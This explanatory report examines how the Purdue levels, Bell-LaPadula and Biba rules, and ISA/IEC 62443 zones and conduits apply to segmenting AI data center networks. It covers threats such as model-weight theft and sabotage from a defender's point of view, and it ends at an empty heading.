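# Applying the Purdue model and ISA/IEC 62443 zones and conduits to AI data center networks

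## What networks does an AI facility contain, and why divide them?

The Purdue model and the ISA/IEC 62443 standards are two ways to organize an industrial plant's networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. The Purdue model ranks the plant's systems in levels, from pumps and valves at the bottom to office computers at the top. ISA/IEC 62443 groups them into zones and sets rules for the channels between zones, called conduits. How far do these methods apply to AI facilities, the data centers where companies train and serve AI models?

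### Segmentation, firewalls and lateral movement

On an undivided network, any machine can send data to any other. Network segmentation splits the network into parts and controls what passes between them. The usual tool is a firewall, which NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines as a device or program that controls traffic between networks or machines with "differing security postures". The firewall checks each message against a list of rules, which can refer to the sender's or receiver's address, the application, or the port, a number that identifies a service on the receiving machine. Guidance for emergency call centers from CISA (2023), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes firewalls that block data on any of these grounds and let necessary data through. MITRE's *Network Segmentation* recommends the stricter policy of denying by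 default, in which the operator lists what may pass and the firewall drops everything else.

Boundaries inside a network matter because intruders seldom start on the machine they want. They get in through a weak laptop or a stolen password, then move from one machine to another, which is called lateral movement. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024), gives the example of the 2013 breach at the retailer Target. Several stores had given a heating and air-conditioning contractor access to the corporate network to monitor energy use and temperatures. Criminals obtained the contractor's credentials, moved from there to the payment terminals, and stole the details of about 40 million debit and credit cards. The contractor had no need to reach the terminals, and a boundary between them and the rest of the network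 would probably have stopped the theft.

On an undivided network of 1,000 machines, an intruder who controls one can try to break into the other 999. If the operator splits the network into ten segments of 100 and blocks traffic between them by default, the intruder can try only the 99 machines in the same segment, plus any services the rules open in other segments. Those openings are the weak point, because a firewall that allows connections from a machine's address will still allow them after the machine is hijacked. Smaller segments further reduce the number of neighbors. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025) distinguishes macrosegmentation, which divides a network into a few large areas such as development and production, from microsegmentation, which separates small groups of resources, for instance by letting a server connect only to the servers its task requires. CISA also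 advises anyone who draws a boundary to work out how an adversary could get around it, and to monitor that route if they cannot close it.

### The networks of an AI facility

A large AI facility has seven networks to consider. Most of the machines on them contain accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic for training. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU).

| Network | What it carries | Who or what needs it |
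|---|---|---|
| In-rack links | Intermediate results between accelerators in one rack | The job running on that rack |
| Training fabric | Intermediate results between servers in different racks | The training job |
| Storage network | Training data, saved copies of the model | Compute servers and storage servers |
| Ordinary Ethernet | Logins, job requests, software downloads, users' questions and the model's answers | Researchers, customers, outside services |
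| Management network | Restart commands, low-level software updates, hardware readings | A few administrators |
| Corporate network | Office work, code, staff connections to the cluster | Employees |
| OT network | Readings from and commands to breakers, chillers and pumps | Facility engineers and equipment contractors |

The fastest links are inside the racks, where they form what engineers call the scale-up network. In the racks that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, NVIDIA's NVLink joins 72 GPUs and gives each of them 1.8 terabytes per second, counting both directions. That is about eighteen times what each GPU gets between racks. The scale-up network reaches up to about 10 meters, according to Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues (2025) in *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations*. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* shows that each of the nine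 NVLink switches in a rack has its own port for remote management, which provides another way into what looks like the most private network in the building.

The training fabric carries traffic between racks. During training, thousands of accelerators each compute part of the next correction to the model, then combine the parts and share the result, a step called a collective operation. To make this fast, the fabric uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine reads or writes another's memory without going through its operating system. *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains the version for accelerators, in which the network card accesses the accelerator's memory directly, without an intermediate copy in the server's main memory. The fabric can run on InfiniBand, a specialized network technology, or on Ethernet with the RoCE protocol. The first version of RoCE worked only within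 one local network, but the second wraps the same traffic in ordinary internet packets that routers can forward, so the fabric can extend much further. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a single RoCE fabric that spans several buildings. Its designers divide each building into "AI Zones", which are groups of racks under shared switches and are unrelated to security zones.

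The storage network carries training data to the servers and carries back checkpoints, which are snapshots of a partly trained model that let a run restart after a failure. A checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes, so this network regularly carries the most valuable data in the building. Some operators already keep it apart from the training fabric so that storage traffic does not slow training. The cluster in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) has two physically separate networks, one for collective operations and the other for datasets, checkpoints and cluster management. This layout still puts checkpoints and management traffic on the same network.

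People and outside services connect to the facility over the frontend network, which is ordinary Ethernet. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that each GPU at a Meta site with 83,000 GPUs has 200 Gbit/s (billion bits per second) on this network and 800 Gbit/s on the training fabric. In *Network Fabrics*, NVIDIA's reference design for its Rubin systems, researchers use the frontend network to reach the job-scheduling software, and the cluster uses it to fetch code and data from outside. If the facility also serves models to the public, the requests arrive at an AI gateway. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, describes the gateway as the control point that routes each request to a suitable server and can filter and limit what users send.

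The management network carries little traffic but gives extensive control over the servers. Nearly every server contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard that keeps working when the server's own operating system is down. An administrator can use it to restart the server remotely, change its startup settings and replace its firmware, the software beneath the operating system. An intruder with the same access can do the same, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can survive a reinstallation of the operating system. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the management side a "blast radius multiplier" because one compromise there can spread across the cluster. NVIDIA sees no case in which an ordinary user needs direct access to the management ports.

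The corporate network lies outside the cluster but connects to it. For NVIDIA's earlier B300 systems, *Network Fabrics* recommends at least two 100 Gbit/s links to the customer's network. The cluster's routers announce paths to the ordinary Ethernet and the management network over this connection. Whether an office laptop can reach a BMC therefore depends largely on the filters the customer sets up.

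The last category is operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. At the Meta site, electricity passes from main switchboards of about 3 megawatts each, through smaller switchboards, to panels that feed the racks. Sensors on those panels measure the load more accurately than the racks' own power supplies, and Ardestani and colleagues use the readings to correct the power supplies' figures. When a panel or switchboard nears its limit, the control system lowers the power limit of every accelerator it supplies, because in synchronized training one slow accelerator slows all the others. The electrical and computing systems therefore have a legitimate reason to exchange data continuously, and cutting the connection would reduce the operator's computing power. The two are not fully separate in hardware either, because NVIDIA connects the power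 distribution units and power shelves in each rack to the same management network as the servers.

Some of the seven networks can share cables and switches. Hoefler and colleagues note that an operator may run the training fabric and the ordinary Ethernet over one physical network. In NVIDIA's B300 design, the ordinary Ethernet and the management network share physical switches, which keep the two apart by labeling each packet with the virtual network it belongs to. The Rubin design carries storage traffic over shared Ethernet in the same way. These boundaries exist only in the switches' configuration, so an intruder who can change that configuration can remove them.

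### North-south and east-west

Network engineers call traffic in and out of a facility north-south, and traffic between machines inside it east-west. The in-rack links, the training fabric and the storage network carry almost only east-west traffic. The link to the corporate network carries north-south traffic, and the ordinary Ethernet carries both. Traditional defenses concentrate on north-south traffic, which crosses few enough connections to put a firewall on each. Lateral movement within a facility is east-west, so MITRE recommends firewalls for both kinds of traffic. Far more of an AI facility's traffic is east-west than north-south, and the Foundation for American Innovation argues that this volume makes ordinary segmentation and inspection less useful for east-west traffic.

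Suppliers do not always use "north-south" and "east-west" this way. NVIDIA describes its whole Ethernet fabric as north-south, including storage, although most storage traffic never leaves the building. This may be because NVIDIA (2025) defines the directions relative to a single server, as the section titles "Node East/West" and "Node North/South" in its guide to a smaller system suggest. In this report, the directions are always relative to the facility.

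### The example facility

The example facility is imaginary and has 16,384 accelerators in about 228 racks of 72. Each accelerator has a 400 Gbit/s port on the training fabric. The facility is training a model with one trillion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. At 2 bytes each, the weights take up 2 terabytes (TB). A 400 Gbit/s port moves 50 gigabytes per second, so a single accelerator could send the entire model in 40 seconds at full speed.

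These figures are ordinary for 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a model whose main training used 6,144 GPUs and a later stage about 10,500, with the same 400 Gbit/s per GPU between racks. Meta's site is larger and has twice the port speed, but it is split into five buildings of about 30 megawatts each. That works out to about 16,600 GPUs per building, so the example facility is roughly equivalent to one of them. The least certain figure is the 2 bytes per parameter, because Guo and Tomlinson describe a shift towards 8-bit formats. At one byte per parameter, the same model would shrink to 1 TB.

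### What operators fear most

The worst outcomes in a plant are physical harm and a stopped process. A false command can open a valve or overspeed a turbine, possibly with people nearby. NIST's guide to OT security is therefore built around the "performance, reliability, and safety requirements" of these systems. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), a summary of the guide, ranks availability first among a typical plant's priorities, ahead of confidentiality.

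Theft ranks much higher for the operator of an AI facility. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the theft may go unnoticed because the original stays in place. Sabotage can be just as hard to notice, since an intruder who alters training data or a checkpoint may leave the operator with an unreliable model after a training run that seemed normal. The Foundation for American Innovation lists both theft and sabotage among the gravest threats and expects the attackers to include states and insiders.

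Both kinds of operator worry about stoppages, but an AI facility is better prepared for them. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest facilities fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed server can halt a training run that lasts several weeks. Operators therefore save checkpoints often and resume from the latest one. However, each checkpoint is another copy of the model that a thief could steal.

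Checkpoints do not help when the power or cooling is out. Guo and Tomlinson leave OT to a separate NIST effort, but they note that an attack on either the power or the cooling system can shut down the service. For these systems, a data center operator has much the same concerns as an industrial plant operator.

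## What is the Purdue model, and does its ranking of levels fit an AI facility?

The Purdue model began as a plan for connecting a factory's computers. Theodore Williams, a chemical engineer, directed the Purdue Laboratory for Applied Industrial Control in Indiana from 1965 to 1994. In the 1980s a committee of the laboratory's international workshop wrote a reference model for computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM), in which the computers that run the machines exchange data with those that handle orders, stock and maintenance. According to Rathwell's *Who Developed the PERA Reference Model CIM?*, the Instrument Society of America (ISA) published it as a book in October 1989, with Williams as editor. From 1989 a consortium of companies and Purdue University built on the book to produce the Purdue Enterprise Reference Architecture (PERA), which also covers the stages of planning and building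 a plant. Engineers now use "Purdue model" and "PERA" almost interchangeably when they mean the model's levels.

Security was a minor concern at the time, one item in a long list of goals. The book's first chapter, the CIM Reference Model Committee's *Why a CIM Reference Model?*, names cheaper operation or higher output as the principal goal. To reach it, the committee wanted plant data to be secure but also "readily available, interactively in real-time, to any employee with a need to know". The committee also meant the model to be "descriptive rather than prescriptive", a list of the tasks that any plant has to perform, whatever equipment it uses.

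ISA then wrote the levels into a standard, ISA-95. In a 1999 draft, ISA took its hierarchy from the Purdue model and focused on the boundary between level 3, where staff run production, and level 4, where the company plans it. ISA wanted to reduce the risk, cost and errors of connecting the two sides. It assigned functions to the plant side by considering whether they were critical to meeting safety and other regulations, whether the plant's reliability depended on them, and whether operators needed their information for their jobs. The finished standard followed in 2000, according to Control Global's *Is the PERA model still pertinent?* (2022).

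### Six levels and one sensor

The PERA website shows what each level does with readings from a sensor that measures the flow of feedwater, the water pumped into a boiler to replace what leaves as steam. PERA's *Why Does the Enterprise Architecture Have Levels* adds the time scale on which each level works. *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures*, from the security training organization SANS Institute, describes the systems at each level ("ICS" stands for industrial control systems).

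| Level | Typical systems | Use of the feedwater reading | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, pumps | Measures the flow at the highest practical rate | Continuous |
| 1 | Controllers | Adjusts the flow valve twice a second | Milliseconds to seconds |
| 2 | Operators' displays for one process | Shows a sample every 1 to 5 seconds | Seconds to minutes |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, production records | Feeds one-minute averages to an optimizer or alarm system | Minutes to hours |
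| 4 | Business network at the site, production scheduling | Calculates the unit's performance from hourly totals | Hours to days |
| 5 | Corporate network, accounting, long-term planning | Plans heater inspections from monthly totals | Days to weeks |

At two readings a second, the controller uses about 5.2 million readings in a 30-day month, while level 5 receives one number. Data is also less urgent at higher levels. A reading is useless to the controller after a few seconds, but an engineer studying the unit's performance can work with data several days old. Failures also do less harm at higher levels. Level 5 systems can stop for hours or days with minor consequences, but a prolonged loss of the link between the controllers and the operators' displays may force the plant to shut down.

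Security Boulevard's *Revisiting the Relevance of the Industrial DMZ (iDMZ)* (2021) finds that engineers agree only that level 0 is the physical process and level 4 is the enterprise. The model's original publication put the operator's console at level 1, but most current diagrams put it at level 2. The PERA website describes five to seven levels as typical and notes that the same application might be at level 3 in one plant and at level 4 or 5 in another.

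### From a design habit to a firewall rule

Security engineers take from the model the rule that traffic passes only between adjacent levels. The rule started as advice about efficiency. According to the PERA website, an application mostly needs data from the level just below it, so designers should optimize the network for traffic between adjacent levels. The website also lists exceptions. An engineering system at level 5 may need one-minute averages, and cost figures may go straight from level 5 to an optimizer at level 2 or 3.

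Security engineers made the habit stricter. Plants once kept their control systems off the business network altogether, an arrangement called an air gap. When companies wanted more data from production, they connected the two networks and used the levels to decide where to put firewalls. *OT Security Dozen Part 3*, published by ISA's cybersecurity alliance (ISAGCA), recommends firewall rules that stop level 4 machines from communicating directly with levels 2, 1 and 0. With these rules, an intruder on an office computer cannot send a command directly to the feedwater controller, and has to take over a level 3 machine first and use it to reach level 2.

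These barriers matter because the equipment at the lowest levels has few defenses of its own. *Cyber security of OT networks* (Vardhan, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) notes that Modbus, a common protocol for sending commands to controllers, has no built-in authentication or encryption. A controller that uses it cannot distinguish an operator's command from an intruder's. Controllers also commonly stay in service for 15 to 25 years, well after the manufacturer stops supporting them.

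The boundary between levels 3 and 4 gets the most protection. Security engineers added a demilitarized zone (DMZ) there, called "level 3.5", where all traffic between the plant and the business must stop before continuing. Control Global notes that neither level 3.5 nor level 5 belongs to the official model, which ends at level 4. SANS adds a lighter boundary between levels 2 and 3. Plants often build this one from simple router filters, because a full firewall might delay traffic that the process depends on.

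### Is the model dead?

At an industrial security conference in 2019, Brad Hegrat and Joel Langill debated whether the Purdue model was dead. Hegrat argued that "convergence killed it", meaning the merging of plant and business networks. In its account of the debate, the SANS Institute found some merit in both positions. Since then, people who want to retire the model have pointed mainly to three kinds of connection that bypass its levels.

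Cloud-connected sensors are the most common example of data skipping levels. Automation World's *Is the Purdue Model Still Relevant?* describes sensor data that goes directly from level 0 to level 5. ISACA's *Benefits of Adopting Secure Access Service Edge for Operational Technology Security* calls the six-level model obsolete where the plant and the business each have their own direct connection to the cloud. Control Global describes a harder case, in which a sensor at level 1 also supplies an AI model running outside the company. The AI model's output may return to a level 2 function without passing through level 4.

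Remote vendors skip levels as well. A pump manufacturer's engineer may need to reach a controller from another country, and allowing this saves the plant labor and time. In January 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from six other countries published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which accepts such access and sets conditions for it. The vendor should connect to a DMZ, where an intermediary relays the session, so that the controller is never exposed to the internet. The guidance also recommends that every connection between the plant network and the outside start from inside the plant.

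Virtualization removes the physical separation between levels. OT Security Notes' *Purdue Model Limitations* (2026) explains that the model depends on clear physical boundaries, which virtual machines and software-defined networks do not have. One server can run both the operators' display from level 2 and the production database from level 3, with only software between them. The PERA website describes a similar problem with private 5G networks. Every device shares one radio network, so devices are separated only by the network's configuration, which is complex to manage and open to mistakes and attacks. AI facilities that run several networks over shared switches have the same weakness.

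Langill defended the model but accepted that as a network architecture it "is probably dead". He valued it for showing how the parts of a plant fit together and why engineers created a hierarchy. Control Global likewise calls it a functional model that people mistake for an architecture because real systems so often followed its outline. On this view, a production scheduler that moves to the cloud still does level 4 work and still should not adjust a valve.

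Many plants no longer connect their equipment according to the Purdue levels, as critics say, but the functions those levels describe have hardly changed, as defenders say, so the two sides disagree less than the debate's title suggests. The model helps an engineer notice that a cloud service is about to control a boiler. It helps much less in deciding whether to allow the connection, because the adjacency rule always forbids it and plants have good reasons to make exceptions.

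### The levels on the computing side

The power and cooling controls of an AI facility are OT, and their pumps, breakers and controllers fit the levels much as a plant's do. The computing systems are harder to place. If they are ranked by time scale, the accelerators belong at level 0 because they exchange data constantly during training. The software that starts and supervises jobs would be at level 2 or 3, and the corporate network at levels 4 and 5. Every system then has a level, but two regularities that make the ranking useful in a plant do not hold.

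One assumption behind the Purdue model's ranking is that data shrinks as it moves up the levels. Some of an AI facility's data does shrink, as the feedwater readings do. Thousands of temperature measurements become an hourly average, and a long training run becomes a curve of the model's errors. Checkpoints do not shrink. If the example facility finishes training and the company wants to serve the model from another site, it has to send out all 2 TB of weights. A very large transfer from the bottom level to the top would be a sign of trouble in a plant, but in an AI facility it could be either theft or part of a product launch.

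The Purdue model's ranking also treats secrecy as less important toward the bottom. According to the PERA website, priorities change at the boundary where the plant's firewall usually stands. Office systems above it put confidentiality first, then integrity and availability. Systems below it put safety first, then availability, integrity and confidentiality. But an AI facility's greatest secret is at the bottom, because the model's weights are in the accelerators' memory whenever it runs.

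This affects which direction of traffic the operator should worry about. Leaked feedwater readings tell a competitor how much steam the plant makes, but a false command that closes the valve can make the boiler run dry. A plant can therefore let readings out freely and concentrate on keeping false commands out. Some plants enforce this with a one-way gateway, hardware that physically lets data pass in only one direction. ISAGCA suggests placing one between levels 2 and 3, where it protects the controllers from any attack that begins at a higher level.

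An outbound-only gateway would not protect model weights, because a thief could send them out through it, and it would also block incoming training data. Reversing the gateway keeps the weights in, but it also admits anything an attacker has hidden in the data or code, and leaves no way to send the finished model to customers.

Starting connections from inside, as the NCSC advises, prevents outsiders from opening a connection to a plant. It gives less protection against the theft of model weights from an AI facility, because most connections carry data both ways once they are open, and an intruder who already controls a server in the training cluster needs only an outbound connection to send the weights out. ISAGCA's advice to make outbound rules as strict as inbound ones is a useful precaution in a plant but essential in an AI facility.

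### Secrecy and integrity pull in opposite directions

In 1973 David Bell and Len LaPadula proposed rules to address the underlying problem in military computers that hold documents at several ranks of secrecy. Under the Bell-LaPadula rules, a program may not read data ranked above it ("no read up") or write to a place ranked below it ("no write down"), so information can move only toward higher secrecy. The ban on writing down guards against Trojan horses. For example, if an officer with access to secret files runs a text editor that covertly copies them to a public folder, the rule blocks the copy even if the officer suspects nothing.

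Two years later Ken Biba reversed the rules to protect integrity, meaning the trustworthiness of data. Under his rules, a program may not read data that ranks below it in trust or write to a place that ranks above it, so information can flow down to less trusted levels but not up. Railways apply roughly the same principle. Passenger information screens take data from the signaling system but must have no influence on it.

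Suppose the operator of the example facility gives each system a single rank for both secrecy and trust, with the training cluster high and the office network low. The cluster needs a code update from the office network. Bell-LaPadula allows this, since a high-ranking program may read low-ranking data, but Biba forbids it, since the update might contain malicious code. If an intruder then tries to copy a checkpoint from the cluster to an office file server, Bell-LaPadula forbids the transfer, but Biba allows it because trusted data is only moving to a less trusted place. Ray (2018) points out in the lecture slides *CS 556* that enforcing both sets of rules on a single ranking prevents data from passing in either direction.

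Ray's remedy is to give everything two separate labels, λ for secrecy and ω for integrity. The combined rules are:

- A program may read data only if λ(program) ≥ λ(data) and ω(program) ≤ ω(data).
- A program may write data only if λ(program) ≤ λ(data) and ω(program) ≥ ω(data).

With two ranks of each, there are four classes. The examples here are from an AI facility.

| Secrecy | Integrity | Example | Other classes that may receive its data |
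|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Public code that the operator's staff have reviewed | All three |
| Low | Low | Text collected from the web | High secrecy, low integrity |
| High | High | The weights and the cluster that trains them | High secrecy, low integrity |
| High | Low | An isolated test network where unreviewed code runs on a copy of the weights | None |

Sandhu draws these classes as a diamond. Low secrecy with high integrity is at the bottom, high secrecy with low integrity is at the top, and the other two are side by side in the middle, with no flow allowed between them. A plant mostly uses the top and bottom classes. Its controllers have few secrets and need high integrity, while its business network holds prices and contracts and is exposed to email. Both sets of rules allow data to flow from the controllers to the business network and forbid the reverse. One ranking is therefore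 enough for a typical plant, although a plant with a secret recipe would have a mild version of the AI facility's problem.

The weights are in the middle of the diamond, and the rules forbid the two transfers that an AI company most needs. Web text has too little integrity to enter the training cluster, and the model's answers may not go out to the public because they come from a high-secrecy system. In one version of Biba's approach, an object is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy input, so a model trained on web text would have low integrity however carefully the operator guarded the cluster.

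Military systems had the same problem and relied on trusted exceptions. The standard example is a word processor that an analyst uses to cut a top-secret document down to a secret one. Plants also make exceptions, because production schedules and cost figures have to travel from the business network to the plant. The PERA website suggests that someone verify the cost figures before the optimizers use them, which is practical for a few numbers.

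In an AI facility, the exceptions carry the main traffic. A filter has to screen training data for trustworthiness before it enters, and the AI gateway has to screen answers before they leave, because no one can read all the text that goes into a trillion-parameter model or every answer it gives the public. The two sets of rules offer no guidance on protecting these programs, although an intruder who controls either program has a permitted route through the boundary. The two labels are useful to an operator mainly because they show where those routes are.

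### Systems that belong to no single level

Some systems in an AI facility have to reach every level at once. The clearest example is the management network, through which an administrator can reprogram almost any server and, in NVIDIA's designs, reach the racks' power equipment. Its function would put it at level 2 or 3, but it gives direct control over levels 0 and 1 across the whole facility. Plants have similar systems for distributing software updates, and ISAGCA advises giving them their own subnetwork within level 3 and filtering traffic between it and the others. An AI operator can do the same, but the level number would still be a poor measure of the danger, because this subnetwork can reach more equipment than any other.

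Monitoring also spans the levels, since it collects data from all of them. In a plant, logs and readings can leave through a one-way gateway with little risk. On a training server, a monitoring program may be able to read memory that contains weights, and it sends its reports over a permanent connection to the outside. Under the Bell-LaPadula rules, a program that reads secret data may not write to a less secret place, so it would need an exception to alert an engineer's phone. Some monitoring also triggers action, like the panel readings that lower the accelerators' power limits at Meta's site. A false reading could therefore slow a training run, so the operator has to protect the integrity of these measurements as well as the secrecy of the servers' data.

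Researchers are the hardest to place in the Purdue levels. Rathwell explains in *What is the Purdue Reference Model for CIM?* that the original model leaves out research and development and any manufacturing task that requires human innovation, and covers only functions that engineers can define in mathematical or program terms. The omission matters little in a plant, because the research department does not normally experiment on production equipment. It matters more at an AI company, where much of the research takes place on the training cluster itself.

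The model also limits where people may run new programs. According to the PERA website, level 3 is the lowest level that supports "discretionary programming", meaning programs that the plant's own staff write as they need them. Levels 1 and 2 allow only configuration, for reliability. A researcher at an AI company, however, writes a program on a laptop at level 4 or 5 and runs it on the accelerators at level 0, perhaps several times a day. The operator can satisfy the adjacency rule by having the researcher submit the program to a queue, from which the cluster collects it, so that the laptop never connects to a server. But the program still runs next to the weights, along with anything an intruder added to it on the laptop.

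## How does ISA/IEC 62443 divide a system into zones and conduits?

Under ISA/IEC 62443, the owner works out what an intruder could do with each part of the plant, groups equipment that needs the same protection into a zone, and controls the channels between zones, called conduits. The Purdue model assigns every system a level, even where the level is a poor guide to the danger. Zones don't have to follow those levels, so a management network that reaches all of them can have its own zone.

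Two organizations write the series. ISA, which published the Purdue model and is now called the International Society of Automation, set up the ISA99 committee for this work in 2002. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body in Geneva, began working closely with the committee around 2010. The two organizations now publish mostly identical texts under their own names. The series covers industrial automation and control systems, the kind of OT that runs plants.

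| Part | Subject | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | Terms and concepts | 2009 |
| 2-1 | The owner's security program | 2024 |
| 3-2 | Risk assessment and division into zones | 2020 |
| 3-3 | Technical requirements for whole systems | 2013 |

Part 3-2 contains the method for drawing zones. *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), IEC's edition of that part, is intended for the plant's owner, the integrator who assembles the control system, product suppliers, service providers and the authorities who check compliance. The owner also needs part 2-1 to maintain the zones after the integrator leaves. ISA wrote the 2024 edition of part 2-1 so that owners can choose how to meet its requirements, and added a maturity model for evaluating those requirements. Belliardi's slides on AI in manufacturing note that a new edition of part 1-1 is under way.

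### What counts as a zone or a conduit

IEC defines a zone as a "grouping of logical or physical assets based upon risk or other criteria". The other criteria include the assets' function and location, who needs access to them and which organization is responsible for them. A conduit is a "logical grouping of communication channels that share common security requirements", and it connects two or more zones. Every asset in the system, including switches and cables, belongs to either a zone or a conduit.

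A conduit is drawn as a line but usually includes equipment. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (Braband, 2016) gives the example of two railway safety zones that communicate through an encrypted tunnel. The conduit consists of the gateways at both ends and whatever network lies between them. Strictly speaking, the computers that manage the gateways form a third zone with its own conduits. This zone needs strong protection because an intruder who controls it can change what the gateways let through.

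ISAGCA's *How to Define Zones and Conduits* adds practical rules. A zone can contain smaller zones, but a conduit cannot contain smaller conduits or pass through more than one zone. One conduit can serve several zones, and one machine can use several conduits. An industrial controller can easily have ten or more conduits. The boundaries can also exist only in software. IEC (2025), in a specification on internet-connected industrial equipment, calls for virtual zones and conduits as well as physical ones.

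Zones differ from Purdue levels in two ways. Zones are based on risk, so two controllers at the same level can be in different zones if one of them could do far more harm. Zones also do not have to be ranked. The Purdue adjacency rule forbids any connection between level 1 and level 5, but in a zone plan, a conduit can join any two zones if it meets the security requirements the owner has set for it.

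Electricity grids show why this flexibility is useful. Some companies now coordinate thousands of home batteries and small solar plants over internet connections that cross several Purdue levels and bypass the grid operator's network boundaries. In *Cybersecurity in Power Grids*, Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez and colleagues (2026) recommend a zone-and-conduit analysis for these companies' platforms and consider the method in part 3-2 more flexible than the Purdue levels.

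The two models are still closely related. Cisco's *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3* (2022) explains that the architecture in part 3-3 uses the Purdue levels to map functions, then divides those levels into zones. Many plants therefore have zones that closely resemble Purdue levels.

### From a boiler house to a zone plan

Suppose the owner of a small boiler house wants to apply part 3-2. The boiler has a feedwater sensor, a valve, a controller and an operators' display. A separate safety controller shuts off the burner if the water gets too low. A server keeps production records, and a few wireless sensors measure pipe temperatures. A contractor sometimes plugs in a laptop, and the burner's manufacturer can connect from abroad.

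The owner first defines the "system under consideration", which is all the equipment needed for a complete automation solution, including its network. The owner marks the system's perimeter and lists every point of access. Here the office network is outside the perimeter, and the points of access are the office link, the manufacturer's connection, the wireless receiver and any socket the contractor can use.

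In the second step, the initial risk assessment, the owner assumes the system has no defenses and estimates the worst that could happen if an intruder took it over. Plants with hazardous processes usually have studies of possible accidents, and the assessors can take the worst cases from them. In the boiler house, an intruder could close the feedwater valve and keep the burner firing until the boiler runs dry and bursts.

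The third step is to divide the system into zones and conduits. IEC gives standing advice on five things to separate:

| What to separate | Why | In the boiler house |
|---|---|---|
| Control systems from business systems | Different functions and managers, and only the control side can directly cause physical harm | The office network stays outside the firewall |
| Safety systems from other controls | A compromise could injure people, so they need stronger protection | The low-water shutoff has its own zone |
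| Devices that connect temporarily | They may also connect to other networks | The contractor's laptop |
| Wireless devices | Walls and locked doors do not contain radio signals | The temperature sensors, with the receiver as their conduit |
| Devices that connect through outside networks | They are beyond the site's physical boundary | The manufacturer's support computers |

If the owner cannot separate the safety system from other equipment, the whole zone counts as a safety zone. The standard also allows exceptions for temporary devices, such as a handheld tool that technicians use in only one zone and never connect to another network.

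The feedwater sensor, valve, controller and display can share a zone, although they cover Purdue levels 0 to 2, because they have the same security requirements and have to keep working together if the owner cuts the link to everything else. The safety controller is at level 1, like the feedwater controller, but it is in a different zone. If the two controllers shared a zone, an intruder who reached the feedwater controller could also try to disable the shutoff.

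In the fourth step, the owner compares the initial risk with the tolerable risk, which is the level the organization will accept. If the initial risk is higher, the owner must carry out a detailed assessment. IEC advises owners to consider legal requirements when setting their tolerable risk, but each sets its own level, so two owners of identical boilers can differ on whether a detailed assessment is needed.

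The fifth step, a detailed risk assessment, is the longest. For each zone and conduit, a team lists the possible attackers, the routes they could take and the known weaknesses of the equipment. The team estimates the likelihood and impact of each attack as if there were no defenses, then sets a target security level (SL-T). Next it estimates the risk that remains with the existing defenses in place. If this residual risk is too high, the owner can add defenses, accept the risk or transfer it, for example to an insurer. One defense is to move an asset into a better-protected zone, so the detailed assessment can change the partition from step three. ISAGCA warns that many people stop at the initial partition, which is a correct start but not enough.

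The sixth step is to write everything down in a requirements specification. It includes drawings that place every asset in a zone or conduit, the assumptions about the site and its attackers, and the tolerable risk. Finally, the owner's management has to approve the results, because the people who carry out the assessment are often outside specialists and seldom have the authority to accept a risk on the owner's behalf.

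A team could use these seven steps to assess the theft of model weights in the same way as a burst boiler, because IEC's definition of a consequence includes the loss of information such as intellectual property. The industrial assumptions come mainly from the requirements and levels the team then has to apply, rather than from the steps.

### Seven requirements and four kinds of attacker

The series groups its technical requirements under seven headings, called foundational requirements. Cisco's account of their purposes can be condensed as follows:

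| Foundational requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 1. Identification and authentication control (IAC) | Establish who or what is asking for access |
| 2. Use control (UC) | Limit what each user, program or device may do, and monitor it |
| 3. System integrity (SI) | Prevent unauthorized changes to equipment, software and messages |
| 4. Data confidentiality (DC) | Keep stored and transmitted data from unauthorized people |
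| 5. Restricted data flow (RDF) | Limit communication through zones and conduits |
| 6. Timely response to events (TRE) | Detect violations, keep evidence and notify the right people |
| 7. Resource availability (RA) | Keep essential functions running, even during an attack |

Braband assigns four of the seven foundational requirements (IAC, UC, SI and TRE) to integrity and one (RA) to availability. The other two, DC and RDF, mainly serve confidentiality. This balance suits a plant, where confidentiality is usually the lowest priority. The Bureau of Indian Standards' synopsis of part 3-3, *Industrial Communication Networks* (2013), stresses that security measures must not stop essential services or emergency procedures.

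For each foundational requirement, the owner chooses a level from 0 to 4. Level 0 means no requirement, and the others correspond to kinds of attacker:

| Level | Violation to withstand | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| 2 | Deliberate, by simple means | Few | General | Low |
| 3 | Deliberate, by sophisticated means | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
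| 4 | Deliberate, by sophisticated means | Extensive | Specific to control systems | High |

Security level 1 covers mistakes such as an engineer sending a command to the wrong controller. Levels 3 and 4 differ only in the attacker's resources and motivation, and the definitions don't quantify either. Part 3-3 sets specific technical requirements for each level. In *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, Braband (2017) counts 41 requirements for level 1 and finds that existing railway safety standards directly cover more than half of them.

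### Choosing the numbers

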